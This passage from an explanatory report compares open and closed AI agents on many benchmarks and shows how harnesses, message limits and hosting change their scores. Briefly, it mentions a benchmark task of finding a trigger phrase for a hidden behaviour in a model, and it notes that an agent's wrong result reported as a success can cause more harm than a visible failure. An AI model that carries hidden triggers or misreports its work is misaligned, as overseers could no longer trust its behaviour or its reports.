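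Overall, the two models differ by 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4.0 to +5.1. That is within the 10-point margin that Karmakar and Chatterjee had set in advance for calling two models equivalent. However, the closeness of the scores depends heavily on one task. All nine of GPT-5's failures on tier A0 came from an incident summary in which it paraphrased the source in technical terms that a keyword matcher did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count these as real failures because Gemma passed the same check every time. Based on the tier results, GPT-5 would lead by about three points without that task.

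Gemma and GPT-5 have similar scores on tiers B, C and D, but there are too few paired runs to establish equivalence. On tier E, Gemma failed every run and GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 did not outperform every open model on that tier, where Mistral's Ministral 3 8B scored 16%, but no model in the study was reliable enough to use for tier E tasks.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs. The open models attempted each task in five wordings, five times per wording, with random token sampling turned off. Most of their scores are multiples of 4%, as would be expected if the five repeats usually gave the same result. If so, the 125 runs per tier contain little more information than 25 would, and all of them come from five tasks. The published intervals account for variation between wordings and runs but not for the choice of tasks.

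Model size was a poor predictor of performance. Ministral 3 3B passed 88% of the single-call runs, while the 14B model of the same family passed 24%. The 24B Mistral Small 3.2 dropped from 93% on tier A to 16% on tier B. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that the model's tool-call format was incompatible with the software that read the calls.

Gemma cost 0.22 cents per passed task on a Mac costed at 50 cents an hour, compared with 3.27 cents for GPT-5 at OpenAI's prices. That made Gemma about fifteen times cheaper, though on a rented data-centre processor it was only about three times cheaper. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and AgentFloor in May 2026, so Gemma's result against GPT-5 fits Epoch AI's estimate that models for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, but it does not show that Gemma matches the closed models of 2026.

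### Conversations with customers

The flight change described earlier has the form of a task in τ-bench, a family of customer-service tests. A language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow the company's rules, and the final state of the database determines the score. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) lists 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in the original. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too, so the agent must also guide the customer's actions.

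Open models did well on these tests early. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally* reported that the model scored 93% on the telecom tasks in November 2025, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded. A test is of little use for ranking leading models once they score that high. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the telecom test and τ³-Banking, a later test from the same family, as legacy evaluations.

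Artificial Analysis had replaced τ³-Banking in its index with AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows in business software. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 73% on this test and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70%, a small difference. K3 scored 58% in the same comparison, but Artificial Analysis had given it 53% in July. Changes in the test or in how the company ran it can apparently move a score by more than the gap between the two leaders.

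ToolTurns covers many more tools and leaves out the company rules. It has 2,620 problems and 11,004 functions drawn from a public marketplace, and each problem gives the agent about 27 of these functions on average. The first request is deliberately vague. In one problem with 48 functions, the user asks when "a big game" takes place and explains only if asked that they mean the Los Angeles Lakers in October. After the first answer, the simulated user asks two follow-up questions that depend on the conversation so far. A language model then judges whether the agent fully met each of the three requests.

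| Model | Access | Requests met | Dialogues with all three met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 69.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | closed | 64.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 61.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 60.9% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | closed | 57.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | closed | 56.3% | 26.0% |
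| gpt-oss-120b | open | 55.2% | 24.9% |

The two best open models are within about two points of Opus 4.8 on single requests. Opus 4.8 was the only large closed model in the comparison, and Anthropic had released stronger ones by November, so the best open models probably trail the best closed ones by more than this. If the outcomes of the three requests in a dialogue were independent, Opus 4.8 would complete about 34% of dialogues (0.696³). It completed 39.8%, so its successes tend to fall in the same dialogues.

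All nine models did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request. GLM-5.2 fell from 74.1% to 64.8% and Opus 4.8 from 74.7% to 68.6% by the last question. Part of this drop may come from the scoring. The judging model is given only the tool results for the current request, so it can mark down an agent that correctly reuses something it found earlier. Gholami and colleagues have not measured the size of this effect. Overall, the judge's ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters, with a kappa of 0.68, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

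A language model also rated the quality of each dialogue, but its ratings were a poor guide to success. GPT-5.4-mini received the best overall rating, with high marks for consistency and efficiency, but met only 56.3% of requests. GLM-5.2 ranked seventh on quality and second on success.

### Terminal and software work

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task to complete on the command line and checks the result with tests written for that task. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. In the comparison Moonshot AI published with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Each task is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so K3.1 Pro was less than half a task behind Opus 5.5 and about five tasks ahead of Astra.

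Moonshot combined its own runs with scores published elsewhere, and the agents did not all use the same software. Artificial Analysis made its own run and found K3.1 Pro at 67%, ahead of every other model it had tested. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, scored 64%. The two results agree that K3.1 Pro is among the leaders on this test, though not on whether it is first. Moonshot's figures for some other agent tests, as Franzen lists them, are less even:

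| Kind of work | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 38.1 |
| Questions about financial documents | OfficeQA Pro v2 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| Long programming jobs | SWE-Marathon | 42.5 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| Mixed difficult agent tasks | Agents' Last Exam | 41.8 | 42.6 | 43.2 |

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks, which agents also carry out at a command line. K3.1 Pro trails by 25 and 30 points on these tasks, so skill with a terminal does not automatically carry over to research done in one. Moonshot had an incentive to present its model well, which makes this fairly strong evidence of a real weakness.

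The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is surprisingly large. Artificial Analysis measured K3 at 13%, or about 9 of the 66 tasks, while K3.1 Pro solved about 44. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 56% to 61%. The two models have the same architecture, and Moonshot attributes the gains to much more reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Some of the training tasks may have resembled those in Terminal-Bench, which are public. K3 may also have failed for reasons other than weak programming, such as generating text too slowly to meet a time limit. But K3.1 Pro also improved by 15 points on another benchmark, AutomationBench-AA.

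Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% on version 2.1 in September 2026, while Moonshot's table gives it 58.2% on version 4.0. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that every latest-generation model had solved in all five attempts. They also changed the agents' computing resources.

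Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their changes. One serious fault reduces the score for a task to zero. In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) gives 28% for an October version of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. DeepSeek's model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on this test despite ranking far below it overall.

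FrontierCode, which is private, contributed to a sharp fall in the standing of open models. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, adding FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science at 15% each and dropping three tests. The gap between K3.1 Pro and the closed leader grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. The company had raised the share of private tests and hidden answers to 60%, so familiarity with public questions may explain some of the difference. The subject matter of the new tests also contributed. If Artificial Analysis found the same 25-point deficit on Terminal-Bench-Science as Moonshot did, that test alone would account for almost 4 of the 12 points.

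K3.1 Pro is also unusual among open models. It scores 46 in the revised index, while GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash both score 32, below Anthropic's small closed model Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. A near-tie between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence about other open models.

### Office tasks and projects that take hours

Many office tasks have no single correct answer for software to check, so GDPval-AA uses a model as the judge. Agents prepare presentations, spreadsheets or analyses, using code and web browsing in a standard harness described in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). The judge compares two models' work on the same prompt and chooses the better result. It was Gemini 3 Pro when the test joined the index, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Elo ratings are then calculated from the wins and losses, as in chess.

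In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked third on GDPval-AA with a rating of 1,846, behind Opus 5.5 at 1,866 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 1,857. On the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, Opus 5.5 would win about 53% of comparisons with K3.1 Pro. K3, rated 1,534, would win about 14% of comparisons with its successor. Ratings are comparable only within one edition of the test, and K3 was rated 1,668 in July. The ratings also show which work a judging model preferred, not whether a client could use it. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA and two other tests from its index on 27 October, which removed one of K3.1 Pro's best results.

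AA-Briefcase simulates longer projects, which would take people several weeks and involve many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis keeps the whole test set private. The grade combines a checklist of facts and requirements with comparisons of the quality of analysis and presentation. In July 2026, Kimi K3 passed 51% of the checklist, and Claude Fable 5, then the leader, passed 56%. Artificial Analysis found that K3 matched Fable 5 in analysis but trailed several models in presentation. K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, even though its weights are open. Open models improved quickly on this work within a few months. K3's overall rating was 1,543, compared with 816 for its predecessor, K2.6.

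An older test of long tasks shows a wider gap. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 138 tasks drawn from the work of researchers and developers, grouped into 32 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent builds a board game and then adds features to it over five tasks. A scenario takes an average of about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. Scripts and language models score the results against checklists, and a simulated user tells the agent which requirements it has missed.

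GPT-5.2 had the best score, 56.5%, and GLM-4.6 was the best open model with 38.6%. The five closed models averaged 48.4% and the four open ones 32.1%. These results date from early 2026, and developers have since replaced the models several times, but the differences between subjects are still informative. GLM-4.6 beat GPT-5.2 at building games, 59.2% to 52.2%, and came within about ten points of it at building web pages. On general programming, GLM-4.6 scored 11.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 50.7%.

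AgencyBench also has a small set of tasks using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. GLM-4.6 scored 49.8% on it, close to GPT-5.2's 52.1%. The best closed model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, reached 68.6%. The set has only ten tasks in two scenarios, too few to determine how well open models handle MCP.

Changing the harness affected some scores as much as changing the model did. When Li and colleagues replaced their own harness with Anthropic's on ten of the scenarios, GLM-4.6's score rose from 33.6% to 44.2% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 50.8% to 71.3%, but Kimi K2 Thinking's fell. The average gap between open and closed models in the main test is therefore partly a result of running them all in one harness.

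### Unfamiliar work: editing another model's weights

Developers train agents heavily on programming and office work, so good scores on those tasks may not predict how agents handle unfamiliar ones. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) tests agents on weight-space programming, which had hardly any benchmarks before November 2026. In this task, an agent changes what a small neural network does by rewriting its parameters directly. It cannot use gradients, the calculations normally used in training to work out how to adjust each parameter. It can run code on the weights and, in most tasks, try out the network a limited number of times.

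In the benchmark's 152 tasks, an agent works on language models with 0.36 to 1.7 billion parameters. In some tasks, the agent has to work out how someone made or altered a model, for instance by finding the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. In others, it has to change one behaviour without damaging the model's other behaviour, or teach the model a skill such as writing database queries. Software compares answers with a private key and runs edited models on prompts the agent has never seen. A score of 0 means no improvement on a baseline and 100 means a perfect result.

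| Agent | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 33.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | closed | 29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open | 7.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | open | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | open | 4.4 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | open | 4.1 |

In one of its best edits, GPT-6.1 Sol changed one block of numbers, 0.00026% of a model's weights, and raised that model's accuracy on database queries from 34% to 97%. No open model came close to GPT-6.1 Sol's overall score, but the leading open models were not tested. The test included no Kimi or GLM model and only the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models. Small closed models also did badly, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored between two of them. The results show a large gap between the strongest closed models and small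 models of either kind, but how Kimi K3.1 Pro would score is unknown.

The small models failed in different ways, however. Moreira and Lumburovska found that Claude Haiku 5.5 returned the network unedited in 67% of the runs that called for an edit, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 34%. Both usually stopped early. The open models kept working for at least as many turns as the strongest agents. MiniMax-M2.7 made an edit in 98% of its runs, but 84% of those edits scored zero. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about ten times as much text per run as GPT-6.1 Sol, so its runs cost more (83 cents versus 61) despite its lower price per token.

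The strong agents were better at experimenting. On four skills, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 73.4 when it could try many candidate edits, but 37.2 when it had to design an edit mainly by reasoning about the weights. The comparison between open and closed models has two weaknesses. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the closed models ran in their developers' own command-line programs while the open ones used a plain chat connection. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain a difference of more than 40 points.

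### Where agents go wrong

Lasting constraints cause trouble because every later step has to respect them. Gemma and GPT-5 both did badly on tier E of AgentFloor, but in different ways. Gemma used up its ten steps in 41% of runs and called tools that did not exist in another 36%. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent tool. In 39% of runs it made at least two successful calls and then stopped without finishing, and in 24% it described a plan and made at most one call. It ran out of steps in only 8%, so raising the limit would not help it much.

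Remedies are specific to particular failures. On one tier E task, Ministral 3 8B made the right calls but wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of submitting it. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction to call the submission tool, its successes rose from none in five runs to five in five. The same instruction did not help four other models, which failed before they had anything to submit. A more general remedy, telling the agent to plan first and act afterwards, lowered the scores of all four models tested with it by between 5 and 33 points. Ministral, the worst affected, followed the instruction not to use tools while planning, wrote an answer and never moved on to the next phase.

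Format errors can make a capable model look weak. In ToolTurns, gpt-oss-120b answered in plain text in 56.1% of its dialogues when it should have called the function that closes a request. A real customer might have been satisfied with the answer. A business can often fix this kind of error with a few lines of code in its harness, whereas a model that loses track of a constraint needs better training or closer supervision.

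Error recovery varies widely among both open and closed models. AgencyBench measures it by comparing success rates after one and two rounds of feedback, in which a simulated user lists each unmet requirement and explains the failure. GPT-5.2 rose from 28.1% to 53.1%, or from 9 to 17 of the 32 scenarios. The open GLM-4.6 and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro both rose from 28.1% to only 37.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 6.3% to 25%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. Li and colleagues call these figures Pass@1 and Pass@2, but the figures do not measure the chance of success in independent attempts, because the agent gets new information between attempts.

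Models differ so much in how much they gain from feedback that a test without it can rank them differently from a test with it. On AgencyBench, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 are tied without feedback, but GPT-5.2 is well ahead when feedback is given.

### What the scores leave out about daily work

A benchmark's average depends on its mix of tasks, which may be very different from a company's. AgentFloor gives its six tiers equal weight. If nine in ten of a company's tasks needed a single call and the rest were at tier E, AgentFloor's results predict a success rate of 90% for Gemma and 89% for GPT-5. With an even split between the two kinds of task, they predict 50% for Gemma and 54% for GPT-5. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend sending routine calls to small open models and keeping large ones for long plans, arguing that most calls in deployed systems are short, but they did not measure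 what share are.

Benchmark designers also have to decide in advance what counts as success, and even careful ones get this wrong. Terminal-Bench (2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in its version 2.0. Some tasks had instructions that did not match the tests, and others had limits on computing resources that were too tight for a valid solution to finish. After the repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher in Anthropic's harness. Outsiders cannot look for such faults in AA-Briefcase or PortBench.

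Simulated settings leave out other difficulties. In ToolTurns, the tools return stored results or text generated by a language model, so they don't change as a live service can. The customers are also language models, each with a short list of facts to reveal. Real customers change their minds, omit details they don't realize are important and sometimes give wrong information. Neither AgentFloor nor ToolTurns compares models with human workers, so a model may score 40% on a hard tier because the tasks would be difficult for people too.

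Success rates also leave out the time people spend checking an agent's work. A visible failure wastes one attempt, but a wrong result reported as a success can do much more harm, and a pass-or-fail score counts both the same way. FrontierCode comes closer to addressing this by measuring whether a maintainer would accept the work, but it does not count the time the maintainer needs to decide. For a long change, that time may be most of the remaining human labour.

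## Experiments that vary the harness, the turn limit and the hosting

Leaderboards usually report an agent's score under the model's name alone. Experiments that keep the model fixed show how much the score also depends on the harness, the limits on each task and the server that hosts the model. A faulty connection between model and harness can reduce a strong open model's score to almost zero. Switching between two working harnesses often changes the best open models' scores by less than two points.

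### A message limit that erases finished work

CTI-REALM is a benchmark in which an agent writes rules for detecting hackers. The agent finds a report on a hacking campaign, works out which logs would have recorded the attack and queries them. It then submits a detection query for those logs and a rule in Sigma, a format that other security systems can read. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 26 models, 19 open and seven closed, on the benchmark's 50 tasks in the same harness.

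The published benchmark allows 70 messages per task. An agent that reaches the limit never submits anything, and the scorer gives it zero on every checkpoint, including those it already passed. The table shows the points for an agent whose checkpoint scores equal the averages of GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai's smaller open model.

| Checkpoint | Points available | Agent's score | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
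| Read a relevant threat report | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Identify the attack techniques | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Find the logs that hold the evidence | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Run queries that return data | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Submit the detection query | 5.00 | 0.62 | 3.10 |
| Submit the Sigma rule | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1.32 |

The agent earns 7.43 of 10 points, a reward of 0.74, if it submits in time, but gets zero if it reaches the message limit just before submitting, even though its first four checkpoints were worth 0.30. If it does equally good work on ten tasks but runs out of messages on two, its average reward falls from 0.74 to 0.59.

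DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 12 of its 50 tasks this way. With a limit of 250 messages it lost none, and its average reward rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The 38 tasks that it finished under the lower limit must have averaged about 0.67. If those 38 tasks scored the same in both runs, the other 12 would have averaged about 0.46 under the higher limit. Those 12 were harder than the rest, but their zeros under the lower limit greatly understated how well the agent could do on them.

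### Rewards and costs without the limit

Under the 70-message limit, Kimi K3 had the highest reward, 0.69, but its lead of 0.01 over the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was well within the margin of error. Garg and colleagues then raised the limit to 300 messages, which no run in their final results reached. The table gives some of those results, and its last column shows the score for what the detection query finds when run on the full logs.

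| Model | Access | Reward | Cost of 50 tasks | Detection query when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open | 0.74 | $2 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.72 | $32 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.6 | closed | 0.71 | $28 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 0.70 | $20 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 0.69 | $50 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 0.68 | at least $9 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 0.65 | $24 | 0.75 |
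| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 0.55 | at least $0.28 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 0.34 | $3 | 0.40 |

Open models earned the two highest rewards, but only GLM-5.3-Flash was much cheaper than the closed models. It cost less than a tenth as much as Grok 4.6 or Opus 5, and about a fifth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 cost more than Grok 4.6.

The ranking at the top of the table is uncertain. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.74 in a run with a limit of 150 messages. Two tasks ran out of messages, and Garg and colleagues repeated them with a limit of 300. A separate run of all 50 tasks with the 300-message limit scored 0.703, which would put the model third. The difference between the two runs is larger than the gap between first and third place, so Garg and colleagues claim only that the best open models match the best closed ones.

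The last column is less favourable to the open models. CTI-REALM scores the rows that the agent pastes into its answer and never runs the submitted query, so the result depends partly on formatting. Garg and colleagues ran the queries on the 36 tasks with a usable reference and measured how well the returned events matched it, counting both false alarms and missed events. This measure is closer to what a security team needs, because the team would deploy the query itself. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.75 on it, compared with 0.35 on the benchmark's measure, and overtook GLM-5.3-Flash. Grok 4.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best open model, by only 0.03, which is too little to separate them on 36 tasks.

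### Kimi K2.6 in two harnesses

A harness that misreads a model's output can stop the agent from working. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, which compares agents across languages on tasks in a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. They ran six of their seven models in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Kimi K2.6 scored near zero there, so they ran it in OpenCode instead. In OpenCode, it solved 66.5% of the English tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 68.4% for GPT-5.4 and 62.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

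Caciolai and colleagues traced the failure to OpenClaw, which dropped the reasoning and tool calls that K2.6 sent. A server can stream a model's output in pieces, with separate fields for the reasoning, the tool calls and the text meant for the user. If a harness reads only the text field, the model appears to have done nothing.

The change in score shows that the same model can fail in one harness and compete with closed models in another. The diagnosis that OpenClaw lost tool calls and reasoning is plausible, but the footnote that gives it reports no rerun with OpenClaw repaired and does not indicate which loss mattered more. Losing the tool calls would be enough to produce a score near zero, because nothing the agent requested would happen. Losing the reasoning would do subtler damage, because the model would still see the results of its earlier actions but not the plan behind them, and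 might repeat work or drop a constraint. Moonshot considers the loss of reasoning serious enough that its own service checks whether the harness has sent the reasoning back.

In the same study, Caciolai and colleagues first gave the open models a context window of 131,000 tokens. Up to 44% of runs in Hindi and 34% in Japanese exceeded it, so the researchers repeated the runs that had failed for this reason with each model's maximum window. Without the reruns, part of the apparent language gap would have come from a server setting.

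### Small differences between working harnesses

A model can get very similar scores in different harnesses when they all work properly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on the same 642 software tasks in three harnesses. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command that runs for more than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and, in brackets, the number solved from a set of 51 hard tasks.

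| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed between harnesses. Both were so close to 100% that there was little room for differences, but GLM-5.3 was also steady on the hard tasks. Inkling, a weaker model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, lost up to 7.5 points. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

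These results weaken Brand and Lambert's objection that CAISI's bare harness holds models back, at least for strong models on this kind of programming task. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found that a richer harness made almost no difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 34.3 in OpenCode and 33.7 in mini-SWE-agent. The older V3 and V3.1 gained more from OpenCode, while R1 gained little. This may be because a model needs some skill to use the extra tools, but a very strong one can manage without them.

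Pi and OpenCode would not install in some of the test environments, so Dan and colleagues fixed some incompatibilities before they started. Their study therefore compares working harnesses and gives little evidence of how likely a new model is to fail in a harness nobody has checked.

Closed models' scores also depend on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which changing the harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Small experiments can exaggerate such effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting of the τ-bench harness lowered GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of 15 in the retail set. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score differed by two tasks.

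### The same weights on different servers

Each host of an open model chooses the numerical precision, the serving software and the longest context it will accept. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) compared 19 endpoints, or hosted versions, of gpt-oss-120b. The six endpoints that ran the model at 8-bit precision scored on average 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, than the 13 that ran it at 16 bits, and 9 points lower on the contest AIME 2025. The contest has only 30 questions, and the paper gives two different figures, 9.5 and 12.5 points, for its largest gap between endpoints. The hosts may also differ in other ways, so the lower precision may not explain the whole drop.

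The usable context also varied between hosts. Gao and colleagues measured the longest input on which each endpoint stayed at least 90% accurate, which ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens. A long agent task can exceed 90,000 tokens, so the same agent might stop following its instructions on one host but not on another.

Tool calls depend on two further pieces of software. The chat template converts the messages and tool descriptions into the exact text format that the model saw in training. The tool-call parser converts the model's output back into a structured request. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how both failed when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 tool calls, all valid, while the same model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

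The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM did not pass on a setting that the template needed, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
- When an earlier message contained a tool call but no text, vLLM turned the empty text into a list. The template then copied the list's program code into the prompt.
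- The parser expected identifiers such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded the call.

The evidence for the first fault is strong, because most of the failures disappeared when the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent it to the same model. After the repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls, but 24% of its calls still failed. In some of these, the model had called a tool that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this by blocking any token that would lead to an unavailable tool, so part of its perfect score came from its serving software.

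### Checks on hosts

Moonshot built a public test after users complained that Kimi K2 handled tools badly on some services. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and reports the share of tool calls that have the right structure. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Host | Kimi K2-0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
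| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

A host could run one model well and a related model badly. DeepInfra had a perfect score with K2-0905 but not with K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud did much better with K2 Thinking. On Together, 84.6% of tool calls were correctly formatted. If failures were independent, only 19% of tasks with ten calls would finish without a format error at that rate, though many harnesses let the model try again.

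The test also measures whether a host's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Repeated runs of K2-0905 on Moonshot's own service had an average agreement score of 84%, because the model's output is partly random. Moonshot AI accepts scores above 80%. The host Nebius scored 50.6% and made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's service.

Moonshot competes with these hosts and treats its own service's output as correct, so independent checks are valuable. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 96 endpoints of 13 open models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound", and compared the answers with profiles of 94 models. He found that 92 endpoints gave answers typical of the model they advertised. Of the other four, one served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one matched its advertised model with reasoning switched off, and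 two remained unexplained.

Hosts therefore rarely substituted a different model in October 2026, but they can still run the correct model with different settings. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did and one did so 38% of the time. Parikh also found 19 endpoints that charged for more input tokens than other hosts of the same model, which suggests added instructions or a different template. His method identifies which model is running, so it would probably miss mild damage from quantisation, because a slightly degraded copy still resembles its original more than any other model.

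In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted tokens on 75 endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official chat template. To see whether this affects agents, they offered models several equivalent tools, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which one each model chose. The choices differed clearly from those of a locally run copy on only two of nine endpoints for small models. Small additions to the prompt seem to mostly leave the choice of tool unchanged. The test does not measure whether an agent then completes its task.

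### What a closed service adds to the model

Companies that switch an agent from a closed model to an open one may lose software that came with the closed service. *Open Models are ready for agents. Their APIs are not*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes such a switch. Basic chat works at once, but the new service may have no web search, no place to store uploaded files and no protected environment for running code. The company may also have to shorten long conversations itself. The post gives no measurements, and its author is building a product to fill these gaps.

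Connections to open models are also less uniform. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues tested 18 hosts in late 2025 and found that support for Anthropic's request format averaged 29.7%. When a request failed, some hosts returned a success code with an empty body. A harness that checks only the code may treat the empty reply as the agent's final answer. The team runs a service that routes requests between hosts, so it benefits from showing that hosts differ.

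Good tools can make up for some differences between models. Composio, a company that sells connections to business software, paired the open model MiniMax M3 with its own tools and Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's integrations. *Why Open-Weight Agents Need Better Tool Layers, Not Just Better Models* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) reports that each passed 26 of 31 tasks, at about $0.16 per task for MiniMax and $1.90 for Opus. One task required new time estimates for dozens of issues in a project tracker. Opus's tool saved one issue at a time, and Opus needed 71 turns, while MiniMax could save issues in batches and needed six. The experiment changed the model and the tools together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. That would require running both models with both sets of tools.

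### Hidden ability or part of the product

These faults can be seen as measurement errors. The same Kimi K2.6 model scored near zero in one setup and nearly matched GPT-5.4 in another, so the low score is almost no evidence of its ability. But anyone who ran K2.6 in that version of OpenClaw still had a useless agent. Closed models have such problems too, but their developers control the servers and can correct a fault for every customer at once.

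The first view is better for judging what a release makes possible. Once somebody repairs a template or harness, everyone can copy the repair, and a determined attacker needs only one setup that works. A company choosing a model should give more weight to the second view, because it will have to find the faults itself or pay a host to do so. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with K2.6, attributes many poor results to users choosing the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

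*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers test a model in several harnesses if they want to measure the model itself. Those measuring a finished system can treat the harness as part of it. The paper also found that changing the harness can affect which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. Two harnesses with the same average score may therefore suit different tasks.

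Setup faults probably don't explain the whole gap between open and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weakness in scientific computing appeared in Moonshot's own comparison, and Moonshot knows how to run its model. Setup faults could explain more of the extra lag on private tests, where evaluators often use outside hosts. Evaluators could measure how much by also running the private questions on the developer's own service, but that would reveal the questions to the developer.

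## Records of real use: sessions, costs and adoption

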